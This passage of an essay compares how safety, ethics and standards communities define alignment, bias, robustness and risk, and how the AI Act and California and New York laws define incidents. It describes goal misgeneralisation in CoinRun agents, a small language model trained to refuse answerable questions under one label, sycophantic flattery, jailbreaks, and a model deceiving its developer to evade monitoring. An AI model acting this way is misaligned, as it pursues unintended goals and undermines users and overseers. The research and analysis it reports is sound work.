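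The meaning of "safety" has narrowed in a similar way. In the 32 papers on refusals, researchers typically give a model a set of harmful prompts and score how well it declines to help, which makes safety resemble content moderation. They often take the prompts from existing datasets without checking whether they suit the people who will use the system. A model could refuse every prompt in the set and still endanger a patient by answering an innocent question with bad medical advice.

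The sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, calls this kind of work "thin" alignment. In the podcast interview *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (Nelson and Green, 2026), Nelson gives the example of chatbots that young people have become attached to, in some cases with fatal results. The chatbots had presumably passed some tests and were aligned to that extent. But people were using them for therapy and companionship, which Nelson thinks developers should have expected.

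"Thick alignment" would involve social scientists and the public in the discussion both before and after release. Nelson takes the name from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who used "thick description" for accounts of behaviour that include its social context. One model is the research on ethical, legal and social implications that accompanied the Human Genome Project. That research did not prevent a Chinese researcher from editing human embryos, but Nelson credits it with helping scientists around the world condemn the experiment almost at once.

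Thick alignment covers harms that a set of test prompts would miss, but it is much harder to test because it describes a way of making decisions and gives no score. An engineer and a sociologist could agree that a chatbot should be "aligned" and still plan completely different work.

### "Bias" and "fairness"

Statisticians call an estimate biased if it is wrong in one direction on average. In everyday speech and in AI ethics, bias usually means treating a person or group unfavourably without justification. A model that is unbiased in the statistical sense can still produce very unequal results.

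Suppose a hospital uses a model to estimate each patient's chance of complications, and enrols everyone with an estimate above 50% in a follow-up programme. Groups A and B have 100 patients each, and the model's estimate for each patient is either 80% or 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an 80% chance (enrolled) | 60 | 20 |
| Patients with a 20% chance (not enrolled) | 40 | 80 |
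| Complications the model predicts | 56 | 32 |
| Complications in the hospital's records | 56 | 32 |

For group A, the model predicts 48 complications among the 60 high-risk patients and 8 among the other 40, a total of 56. For group B, it predicts 16 among the high-risk patients and 16 among the others, a total of 32. If the records match these numbers, the model has no statistical bias for either group. Yet the hospital enrols 60% of group A and only 20% of group B, which is unfair if fairness means equal selection rates. It is also unfair if fairness means equal chances of help for patients who will have complications, because the programme reaches 48 of 56 such patients in group A (86%) and 16 of 32 in group B (50%).

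The hospital could instead enrol 40 patients from each group, but it would have to turn away 20 high-risk patients from group A and take 20 low-risk patients from group B. The programme would be the same size but reach 52 patients with complications, down from 64. Whether that is fairer depends on why the groups differ.

The records may be part of the reason. Suppose another 24 of the low-risk patients in group B had complications but did not return to the hospital, perhaps because they could not afford the journey. Both groups would then have had 56 complications, and group B would have needed the programme just as much as group A. The model would still be an unbiased predictor of what the hospital recorded, but it would badly underestimate how many people in group B had complications. An ethics researcher would want to know about those 24 patients, but comparing the predictions with the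 records would not reveal them.

The standards committee SC 42 defines bias as a systematic difference in how certain objects, people or groups are treated compared with others. The hospital's model could count as biased or unbiased under this definition, because the hospital applied the same 50% rule to everyone but enrolled group A at three times the rate of group B. In research on language models, "bias" can also mean stereotypes in the text a model writes, or a political slant. A promise to remove bias from a model is therefore unclear unless it specifies which kind.

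### Interpretability and explainability

"Interpretability" and "explainability" are often used as synonyms. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* puts both under one heading, as aids to debugging and accountability, and lists methods such as SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a result. SHAP might attribute most of a patient's risk score to age and blood pressure. It would not show what the network computed from those inputs, which safety researchers want to know partly to tell whether the network is pursuing a hidden goal. It also would not tell the patient how to challenge the decision, which matters more to ethics researchers.

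The table gives the usual meanings in each community, although individual authors vary.

| Term | Who uses it | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | AI safety community | Preventing harm from AI, sometimes only extinction or loss of control; in many tests, refusing harmful requests |
| | AI ethics community | Protecting people from harm, including harm that present systems do to society |
| | Standards community and safety engineers | Freedom from intolerable risk in a particular use |
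| Alignment | AI safety community | A system trying to do what its operator wants, or acting on human values; in many tests, giving answers that people prefer |
| | AI ethics community | A system suiting the society that uses it, with public discussion of whose values count |
| | Safety engineers | A system requirement, which does not by itself make a system safe |
| Bias | Statisticians | Error in one direction on average |
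| | AI ethics community | Unjustified disadvantage to a person or group, including through stereotypes |
| | Standards community | A systematic difference in the treatment of objects, people or groups |
| Fairness | Computer scientists in several fields | A chosen measure, such as equal selection rates or equal error rates |
| | AI ethics community | Just treatment, which may require changing the data, the decision or the institution |
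| Interpretability | AI safety community | Understanding the computations inside a model |
| Explainability | AI ethics community | Giving reasons that the person affected can understand and act on |

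## Robustness and alignment: what is lost when they are merged

A system is robust if it keeps performing well when conditions change, and aligned if it does what people intend or value. People usually want a system to keep working, so the two properties often occur together, and some writers treat them as a single subject. But a system can reliably do something nobody wanted, and researchers have deliberately produced this result with a simple video game.

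### What "robustness" means

ISO/IEC (2021), a technical report on neural networks, defines robustness as an AI system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". The report mostly deals with changes in the input data, but according to a note, the definition is broad so as not to exclude hardware failure. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, part of a reference work for systems engineers, quotes an older definition that covers only invalid inputs and stressful environmental conditions. No system performs equally well under all circumstances, so anyone testing for robustness has to narrow the newer definition.

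"Performance" is ambiguous too. Software engineers usually use it to mean how fast and efficiently a program runs, while AI researchers mean how well a system does its task, according to the software-quality site arc42's summary of another standard, ISO/IEC 25059. The robustness standards use the AI meaning. A software engineer who missed this might test whether a diagnostic model still answers within a second when many people use it, but not whether its answers are still right.

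Machine learning researchers mostly study two kinds of robustness. Adversarial robustness concerns inputs that someone has altered, often very slightly, to make the system fail. Robustness to distribution shift concerns data that differ from the training data for ordinary reasons, such as a new scanner or bad weather. Individual fields have narrower definitions, and *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) collects several of them. In language processing, for example, robustness can mean how much the words of a text can change before its classification changes. In computer vision, it sometimes means only accuracy on images held back from training.

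A draft standard on statistical testing, ISO/IEC (2025), starts from the system's domain, the range of inputs its makers intend it to handle. For software that transcribes the German spoken in Germany, background noise and cheap microphones test in-domain robustness, while Austrian German tests out-of-domain robustness. The draft also classes adversarial inputs as in-domain. The organisation testing the system measures performance with and without the change, and the system counts as robust if the drop is smaller than a threshold fixed in advance.

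Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Systems that continue learning after release also need safeguards against feedback loops that bias their outputs. Tamponi and colleagues point out that the article gives no metrics or thresholds. They argue that testing for robustness requires first specifying what has to stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes it has to withstand ("robustness to what").

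They illustrate this with two neural networks that look for disease in medical images. Researchers tested one, for kidney cancer, with six kinds of adversarial attack. Others trained the second, for tuberculosis, on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. The two systems are similar, but passing one test would be little evidence that a network could pass the other. The draft standard partly answers the criticism by requiring organisations to document the domain, the changes and the threshold, but it lets them choose all three. Tamponi and colleagues would prefer separate standards for each field of use.

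Europe has no finished standard for this part of the Act. *AI ACT and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, July 2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists no separate robustness standard among the major European projects. The catalogue of DIN, the German standards body, includes a draft titled *AI trustworthiness framework* with the subtitle "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract describes a document about transparency. The Luxembourg sheet also gives the draft's number to a standard on transparency, so only the subtitle does not fit. According to DIN, work began in August 2026 on a further part about accuracy alone.

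### What a robustness test leaves out

The idea common to these definitions fits in one line. Let *m* be the chosen metric, *P* the original conditions and *Q* the changed ones, and let E stand for the average. The system is robust, within a tolerance *ε*, if

E*Q*[*m*] ≥ E*P*[*m*] − *ε*

for every change *Q* on the list. If a system answers 90% of questions correctly under the original conditions and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, it must answer at least 85% correctly under each of the changed ones.

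The formula works for any scoring measure *m*, even a meaningless one. If *m* gives every output full marks, every system counts as perfectly robust. If *m* is accuracy, a system that gets 10% of its answers right both before and after the change also counts as robust.

An average can also hide a problem that is important to ethics researchers. The draft standard mentions a speech recogniser designed for equal numbers of men and women but used where 80% of speakers are men. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it recognises 95% of men's words and 85% of women's. Its average accuracy rises from 90% to 93% in that setting, so it passes the test even though it still serves women worse than men.

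To bring alignment in, let *u* measure how well the result matches what people want. The robustness formula does not contain *u*. If *m* and *u* never differ by more than some small amount *δ*, under either set of conditions, then robustness on *m* does carry over:

E*Q*[*u*] ≥ E*P*[*u*] − *ε* − 2*δ*

The calculation loses one *δ* when it replaces *u* with *m* under the original conditions and another when it replaces *m* with *u* under the new ones. So a robustness test can be evidence of alignment only if the metric still tracks what people want after the change, which a perfect match under the original conditions does not show.

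### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained to play the game CoinRun by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a numerical reward by trial and error. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The 100,000 training levels were all different, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

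Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

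Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 changed levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in the way. The trained agent's small advantage may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

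Training on a hundred thousand levels had not taught the agent to pursue the coin, because the obstacles varied but the coin was always in the same place. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

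The goal the agent had learned is harder to identify. The agent had two parts, one that chose actions and one that estimated how good each situation was. The estimates were highest when the agent was touching the end wall. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The part that chose actions had apparently learned "go right" and the part that made estimates had learned "get to the wall", but neither had learned "get the coin".

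In a hypothetical test, such an agent plays 1,000 levels with the coin at the end and 1,000 with the coin elsewhere, and the tester sets a tolerance of 5 percentage points.

| Metric (invented numbers) | Coin at the end | Coin elsewhere | Drop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the end of the level | 950 | 950 | 0 points | Pass |
| Collects the coin | 950 | 120 | 83 points | Fail |

Before the change, the two metrics give the same number, so the data give no reason to prefer either. A tester who chose the first would correctly report that the agent is robust on that metric. To choose the second, the tester has to learn from the people who wanted the agent what the coin is for.

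### Newer results

Games with a single coin leave open whether an agent that has learned the wrong goal behaves consistently or just gets confused. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, most of them in two stages with a different target in each. The agents saw only one object at a time in training. Brown and Young then tested every agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs. Confused agents would have been hard to predict, but when Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs.

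The agents also kept valuing features of their first target after training on the second. This matters for language models because developers train them in several stages, and a late stage that looks successful may leave an earlier goal in place.

The feature an agent learns to follow is difficult to guess. Brown and Young's agents generally followed shape more than colour, but in one of the maze experiments by Langosco and colleagues, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

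Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a comparable failure into a small language model, Gemma 3 1B. They trained it to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions correctly if they are labelled A and refuses if they are labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. At first the model played each character about half the time. Barzdukas and colleagues then rewarded it for correct answers to questions labelled A. Its accuracy on those rose from 40% to 63%, and its accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero.

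The questions were the same under both labels, and 63% is close to the original model's 65.1%, so training had selected Alice without removing the model's ability to answer. When Barzdukas and colleagues used years as labels, training on tasks from 2025 left the model underperforming on those from 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 did not help with 2027. They designed the model to fail in this way, so the experiment shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they are.

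### Four combinations

These experiments supply real cases for most of the ways in which robustness and alignment can combine.

| Robust? | Aligned? | Case | What happens after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | CoinRun agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level | It collects coins wherever they are |
| Yes | No | CoinRun agent trained with the coin always at the end | It still reaches the end but ignores the coin |
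| No | Yes | Image classifier that an adversarial example fools (the nearest case) | It gives the wrong label, with no sign of a different goal |
| No | No | Language model rewarded only on questions with label A | It refuses questions with label B that it could answer |

In the second row, the metric is reaching the end. If it were collecting the coin, the same agent would belong in the fourth row.

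The third row is the least certain. A person can mean well and still make mistakes, and an AI system should be able to do the equivalent, but it is not obvious that an image classifier has a goal. Langosco and colleagues admit that failures of capability and failures of goal are difficult to separate in such systems. For example, a classifier that identifies cows by the grass around them might be bad at recognising cows, or it might be doing a different task well.

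### What an auditor or a funder gets wrong

Suppose an auditor examines a model that decides which emergency patients see a doctor first. The developer has measured how closely the model's ranking matches the order in which nurses saw past patients. The match is 91% at the hospital that supplied the data and at least 89% at three others, so the model is robust by any reasonable standard. If the auditor thinks that robustness includes alignment, they may report that the model reliably ranks patients by medical need. But the nurses may have tended to see people sooner if they complained loudly. The model would then have learned to favour such patients, and would do so consistently at all four hospitals.

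Engineers have separate words, verification and validation, for the two checks the auditor needs to make. The glossary in *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as checking "did I build the system right?" and validation as checking "did I build the right system?". The robustness test is part of verification. Validation would involve asking doctors whether the nurses' order was good.

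An auditor who merges the terms can also misjudge how serious a failure is. An agent that fails through incompetence can cause accidents, but Langosco and colleagues argue that one that competently pursues the wrong goal can do much more damage, because it can use its abilities to achieve that goal. Making such an agent more robust could therefore increase the harm. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) repeats a similar warning about methods that improve only capabilities.

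A funder could wrongly assume that money spent on robustness also covers alignment, or the reverse. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents, makes "Safety and Robustness" one of two main dimensions and discusses value alignment only as context. This is a reasonable way to limit a survey, but a foundation that used the same headings for its grants could fill "Safety and Robustness" with work on hostile inputs and conclude that it was funding the whole of safety.

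The list of research priorities in the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) would make it harder to merge robustness and alignment. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when their beliefs are harmful, comes under specification and validation. Defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material an agent reads, are in a different section. A chatbot could resist every hidden instruction and still tell a delusional user that the delusion is true.

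### The case for merging them

Jailbreaks are the most obvious case in which robustness and alignment are hard to separate. When a user disguises a harmful request and the model complies, the disguised request is an adversarial input, so the model was not robust. The model has also done something its developers tried to prevent, so it was not aligned with their intentions. Both descriptions appear in the literature. Qi and colleagues list jailbreak detection among the filters that check an agent's inputs, while Dönmez and Falenska's survey of alignment research includes a group of papers on refusing harmful requests, including disguised ones.

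Both descriptions are correct, and the formula shows why they coincide. The metric here is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, the original conditions are plain requests, and the change is that the requests are disguised. If the model refuses 98% of the plain requests and 60% of the disguised ones (invented numbers), it fails the robustness test. It also fails to do what people want, because they want it to refuse these requests.

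The two descriptions do not agree for other models. A model that has never learned to refuse anything scores 0% on both sets, and one that refuses every request, even for a soup recipe, scores 100% on both. Neither score drops, so both models are perfectly robust on this metric, although neither behaves as people want. It therefore seems best to call a jailbreak a robustness failure of a model whose intended behaviour is to refuse, since this keeps both facts and makes clear how they are related.

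A more general argument is that goal misgeneralisation is itself a failure of robustness, in which the goal fails to survive the change. Langosco and colleagues once held something like this view. An earlier version of their paper used the term "objective robustness failure", which they dropped partly so that the phenomenon would not have two names. They still classify goal misgeneralisation as a failure to generalise to new data, which is the problem that distribution shift researchers study.

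Some evidence suggests that goals and capabilities are hard to separate in practice. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that propose targets for themselves and estimate whether they can reach them. An agent with better estimates rejects more bad targets, which reduces goal misgeneralisation. To make those estimates, it has to understand its own abilities, so the same improvement also reduces capability failures.

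Langosco and colleagues found a way to measure the difference, by calculating whether a program's path looks more like that of an agent heading for a goal or that of a device following fixed rules. In a small grid world, they calculated a 99.99% probability that a program that headed for the wrong place was an agent, and about 7% for one that mostly wandered at random. But they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

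The best reason for the redescription is that it lets researchers apply robustness tools to goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a mouse in a maze whose cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is somewhere else in only 1% of training levels. A mouse that always heads for the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score could easily produce such a mouse.

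Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to train the agent on the levels where it has the most "regret", meaning the largest gap between its score and the best score possible in that level. If the mouse ignores the cheese, an automatic opponent keeps choosing levels with the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to look for it. The researchers prove that an agent within a small margin of the ideal solution to this contest will also score within that margin of the best possible on any later mix of levels from the same environment.

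The experimental results were less clear-cut than the proof. In three test environments, ordinary training produced the right goal only when enough levels distinguished it from the wrong one, between 1% and 10% depending on the environment. The most advanced version of the new method succeeded with as few as one such level in 100,000, but it had to be given the best possible score for every level. When it estimated those scores instead, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complicated environment.

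The redescription gives researchers a precise account of when a wrong goal can survive training and a method that often removes it, but it loses the question of where the right goal comes from. The proof assumes a reliable reward for the true goal in the levels where the two goals differ. That reward is easy to supply when the goal is to reach the cheese. For the emergency model, somebody would have to know which patients should have come first in the cases where the nurses' order was wrong.

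This missing information can be small but necessary, as Armstrong and colleagues' repair to CoinRun shows. Their proprietary program, from the company Aligned AI, worked out two candidate goals: getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person then looked at a picture of each and picked the coin. After further training on that goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of the changed levels. An agent that pursued both goals at once, without the person's choice, did so in 65.42%.

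Describing misalignment as a lack of robustness also leaves out failures that occur without any change in conditions. If developers reward a chatbot for answers that users like, it may learn to flatter them, and it will then do so in training, in testing and after release. Its score never drops, so no test for a drop in performance will detect the flattery.

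## How standards bodies and lawmakers fix definitions

People who test AI systems rarely have to define "robustness" or "risk" themselves, because a committee or legislature has usually done so already. Some of these definitions are only advice, while others help determine whether a company may sell its product. The difference depends on which other committees and lawmakers adopt the definition, and often has little to do with its wording.

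### From proposal to published definition

SC 42, the international standards committee for AI, is responsible for the field's main international vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). The standard defines terms in seven groups, including data, neural networks, trustworthiness and computer vision. It is meant to supply other standards with definitions and to help people with different interests communicate.

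A definition starts in a proposal for new work. A working group of experts writes a first draft, the whole committee comments on the next, and national standards bodies then vote on a draft International Standard. Publication requires approval from at least 75% of the bodies that cast a vote, according to ISO (2007). Each national body can also ask for public comments in its own country, though few people may respond. Lithuania opened a draft amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 for public comment on 12 September 2025 and had received no comments by mid-October, more than halfway through the comment period.

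That amendment, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 1* (2025), concerns generative AI. The first edition of ISO/IEC 22989 came out in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT, and is still current. National bodies voted on the draft amendment from 25 August to 17 November 2025, but in May 2026 it had not moved past the close of voting. The European version is planned for publication on 17 March 2027. SC 42 registered a second amendment in October 2025, and in July 2026 the British Standards Institution's catalogue listed the standard as under review.

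If the standard's first amendment appears on schedule, its terms for generative AI will arrive more than four years after ChatGPT. *Terminology Management Meets AI*, by Khemakhem, Valentini and colleagues, describes a general mismatch of pace. AI developers work in fast cycles, while terminologists check definitions with experts and want concepts to stay stable. The slowness has some value, because a company that writes a definition into a five-year contract does not want it to change every few months.

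CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, adopted ISO/IEC 22989 without changes in June 2023. The national bodies of 34 countries then had until December to make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. The United States has adopted it too, but adoption does not oblige companies to use the definitions.

### One definition, several, or a compromise

ISO/IEC 22989 gives one agreed definition for each concept. ANSI's article *INCITS/ISO/IEC 22989:2022 (2023)* argues that a common vocabulary lets customers compare products for properties such as robustness, safety and privacy. This is true if the people measuring a property mean the same thing by it. When they do not, a committee that needs a single definition may choose one broad enough for everyone to accept, as SC 42 did with "bias".

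NIST, the American standards agency, took the opposite approach in its glossary *The Language of Trustworthy AI* (2023). The glossary collects published definitions and often lists several for one term, each with its source. Readers can see that "fairness" has more than one meaning, which a single definition would hide. But they have to choose among the definitions themselves, so two companies could both promise "fairness" as defined in the glossary and owe their customers different things.

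Governments can also negotiate definitions. In 2023 the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council published the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, a list of 65 terms. Experts from both sides picked terms that were essential to a risk-based approach to AI and whose definition would help the two governments cooperate. They kept the "foundational" terms and left out the "pending" ones, which legislators or other institutions were still defining. For each remaining term, they put a European and an American definition side by side and wrote a final one.

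The experts did not have to negotiate every definition. Both columns define "profiling" with the same sentence from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. For "model validation", the experts chose the European side's definition, from a draft of ISO/IEC 22989, over an American definition from a company called Yields.io.

The entry for "adversarial machine learning" went less well. The experts combined a European definition, which described an input designed to make a model fail, with an American one, which described the practice of designing algorithms that can resist attacks. Their final definition calls adversarial machine learning a practice of resisting attacks, then adds that its inputs are "purposely designed to make a mistake". An official using it to decide what to fund could support either the attackers' methods or the defences against them.

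The council called the list preliminary and said it did not aim at complete harmonisation. A second edition followed in April 2024, at the council's last ministerial meeting before Donald Trump returned to office. The list never had legal force. It left out terms that legislators were still debating, which made agreement easier, but those are the terms for which a shared meaning would matter most. The AI Act, which became law that summer, settled some of them for the EU alone.

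### How definitions travel between standards and law

Committees reuse definitions whenever they can. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), draft European standard prEN 18228, takes definitions from the AI Act, a general vocabulary of quality management, and standards for medical devices and software testing. A note under each borrowed definition gives the source and lists any changes.

Most changes follow drafting conventions for standards. A definition in a standard should be able to replace the term in a sentence, so the drafters removed "means a" from the legal text. They also changed "may" to "can", because "may" in a standard signals permission. Other changes affect the meaning. Under the AI Act, a "serious incident" includes a breach of "Union law" obligations that protect fundamental rights. The draft refers instead to "applicable regulatory requirements", which could also include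 national law, but its note mentions only the removal of "means an". A company that relied on the draft might report incidents that the Act does not cover.

For "AI system", the drafters used the Act's definition rather than the one in ISO/IEC 22989. The two are similar, but the ISO/IEC definition refers to "human-defined objectives" and the Act to "explicit or implicit objectives". The Act's wording better fits systems like the CoinRun agent, which learned an objective nobody had given it. In any case, a standard meant to show compliance with a law has to use the law's meaning.

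Lawmakers can change what a law covers by changing a definition. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act's definition of "safety component". An AI system that is a safety component of certain products counts as high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Improving convenience or performance does not count. For example, lift software that stops the doors from closing on someone would qualify, but software that only shortens the wait would not, unless its failure could endanger people. The EU thus removed some systems from the high-risk class without changing the requirements for that class.

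### Two meanings of "risk"

ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are those of the organisation that uses the standard, and the effect can be good or bad. SC 42's guidance on AI risk, ISO/IEC 23894, builds on ISO 31000. The AI Act instead defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which is the usual definition in product safety. ISO therefore uses both definitions, because Guide 51, which is for writers of safety standards, defines risk the same way as the AI Act.

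In an invented example, a retailer builds its own system to screen applicants for 500 jobs a year. Of 10,000 applicants, 3,000 are qualified, and 200 of these have a long gap in their work history because of illness. The system rejects 100 of those 200, but only 280 of the other 2,800.

A manager who follows ISO 31000 might start from the objective of filling the jobs with capable people at low cost. After the screening, 2,620 qualified applicants remain for 500 jobs, so the errors do not threaten that objective. The manager estimates a 2% chance each year of a legal claim costing €200,000, an average of €4,000 a year, while the system saves €150,000 of recruiters' time.

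An assessor who follows the AI Act estimates the risk to applicants and does not count the retailer's savings. A qualified person with an employment gap due to illness has a 50% chance of rejection, five times the rate for other qualified people. The possible harm is exclusion from work for a reason unrelated to ability, which may be unlawful discrimination.

| | ISO 31000, with the retailer's objectives | AI Act |
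|---|---|---|
| Who bears the loss | The retailer | The applicants |
| What could go wrong | A legal claim | Qualified people lose the chance of a job because they were ill |
| How likely it is | 2% a year | 50% for each qualified applicant with such a gap |
| How bad it is | €200,000 | Exclusion from work and possible discrimination |
| Probable rating | Low | High |

The ratings can also differ in the other direction. If the system broke down for a week before Christmas and recruiters had to read every application themselves, the retailer might lose a lot of money without any harm to applicants' health, safety or rights.

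ISO 31000 lets the retailer decide whether to adopt fair treatment as an objective, and a retailer that did might reach the same rating as the assessor. The draft European standard requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. Two providers could therefore agree on the 50% and still disagree about whether it is acceptable, though the standard would have required both to consider the applicants.

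Writing on AI ethics, Pownall and Kanayama (2025) distinguish the terms differently in *Risks vs. Harms*, where risks lie in the future and harms have already occurred. They complain that companies and researchers confuse the two, and mention a Microsoft taxonomy that lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, although a missing fail-safe hurts nobody until something else goes wrong. They suspect that companies prefer to talk about risk because it makes damage that has already happened seem hypothetical. A safety engineer would object that the harm in a risk assessment usually lies in the future too, so the article adds another definition even though it asks for consistent terms.

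### What the mismatch did to the European standards

The European Commission had hoped to use international standards for the AI Act where it could. In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief published after the Act became law in August 2024, its Joint Research Centre (JRC) explained that this would not work for risk, because the existing ISO/IEC standards mostly address risks to the objectives of organisations that use AI, which is fundamentally different from protecting individuals. The JRC found the same problem in the international work on data governance. For transparency, however, it thought an ISO/IEC taxonomy then in preparation could serve as a solid foundation.

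JTC 21, the European committee, therefore had to write its own risk management standard. The draft follows product-safety principles and covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It explicitly excludes managing the risks that organisations face. An annex deals with ISO 31000. JTC 21 also wrote a new quality management standard, EN 18286, although ISO/IEC 42001 already covered AI management systems.

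The Commission had planned for the work to be finished by April 2025, but slides in a Council of the EU document show that the deadline moved to August 2026, when most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. The mismatch over risk was probably one of several causes. The JRC reported that the committees had trouble agreeing on which new standards the Act required and what each should cover, and it is easier to agree on adopting a finished text than on writing a new one.

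In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC approved exceptional measures to speed up the development of standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they can publish a standard without a formal vote if the public enquiry on the draft has a positive outcome. JTC 21 then deals with the comments from the enquiry in the next version. This saves months, but if someone objects to a definition during the enquiry, the committee may not consider the objection until the definition is already in use.

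EN 18286 still went through a formal vote, which closed in June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks whether a standard accurately reflects the law before citing it in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the citation of EN 18286 to 14 October 2026.

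Following EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity mainly with Article 17, on quality management, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that the standard "changes everything". Drafts on risk management and cybersecurity were out for enquiry in mid-2026. The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is planned for publication in January 2027. In late 2026 the retailer could therefore follow a harmonised standard for its quality management system, but had none for assessing the risk to applicants.

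The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, citing late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

### What counts as an incident

Laws that require companies to report accidents also have to define them. The AI Act uses "serious incident", while California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) and New York's RAISE Act (effective January 2027) use "critical safety incident".

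The AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. SB 53 covers the most powerful models, and most of its definition of an incident concerns physical harm. The definition includes harm that results from a catastrophic risk, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It also includes death or injury after someone steals or alters a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) or after people lose control of a model.

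California's SB 53 requires developers to report one kind of event even if it harms nobody. This is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's definition closely follows California's.

| Law | Term | Usual deadline | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
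| EU AI Act | Serious incident | 15 days after the provider becomes aware of it | 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | |

If the retailer's screening system discriminated against people who have been ill, it could cause a serious incident in Europe but not a critical safety incident in California, even if it ran on a frontier model. A model that switched off its developer's monitoring could cause a critical safety incident in California, but this alone would not meet the European definition. The European definition therefore includes a central concern of AI ethics but leaves out one of AI safety, while the Californian definition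 does the reverse. Adding up "AI incidents" reported under both definitions would combine different kinds of events.

The European deadlines in the table apply to providers of high-risk systems. Since the rules that classify systems as high-risk now start in December 2027 at the earliest, these deadlines probably have little practical effect until then. The developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents without undue delay. Under the Digital Omnibus, if the same company develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it, the report now usually goes to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority.

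### Who takes part, and who can read the result

A definition of harm affects people who are not on the committee that writes it. Corporate Europe Observatory found few people from civil society organisations among the JTC 21 participants it could identify. Job applicants have no organisation of their own there, although trade unions can represent some of their interests.

Terminology specialists also have little contact with the AI committees. Khemakhem and colleagues belong to a working group on terminology and AI in another ISO committee, TC 37. They report a lack of collaboration between TC 37, SC 42 and the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, and they think SC 42's work on language processing treats vocabularies too abstractly. Their group was set up to fill this gap, so they have an interest in reporting it, but a terminology specialist might well have noticed that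 the EU-US entry for adversarial machine learning contained two concepts.

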